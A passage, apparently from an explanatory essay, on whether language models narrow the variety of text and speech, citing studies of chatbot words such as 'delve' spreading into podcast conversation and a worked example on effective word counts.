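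Three other things would also have to be true. Each new model would have to narrow its data as much as the last one did, even if developers adopted the training methods that have restored variety in experiments. People's prompts and edits would have to add too little variety to make up for what was lost. Successive models would have to have similar habits, because a collection that mixes the favourite phrases of 2024 with those of 2026 is more varied than a collection from either year alone.

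The calculation also assumes that human writing keeps its full variety, which may be too optimistic. The latest version of *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model’s Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) analyses 737,083 hours of unscripted podcast conversation. Words that ChatGPT favours, such as "delve" and "meticulous", became abruptly more common after its release, relative to an estimate of their use without it. In an experiment with 496 people, participants picked up a chatbot's words after a short conversation with it.

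Adopting a chatbot's word doesn't in itself reduce variety. If speakers said "explore" 95% of the time and "delve" 5%, and "delve" then rose to 20%, the effective number of words would rise from 1.1 to 1.5. That number would fall only if "delve" went on to displace the alternatives. The declines that Sourati and colleagues found don't show whether people who write without AI are writing more alike, because their monthly figures mix human and generated texts. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) treats the effect of language models on cultural diversity as an open question.
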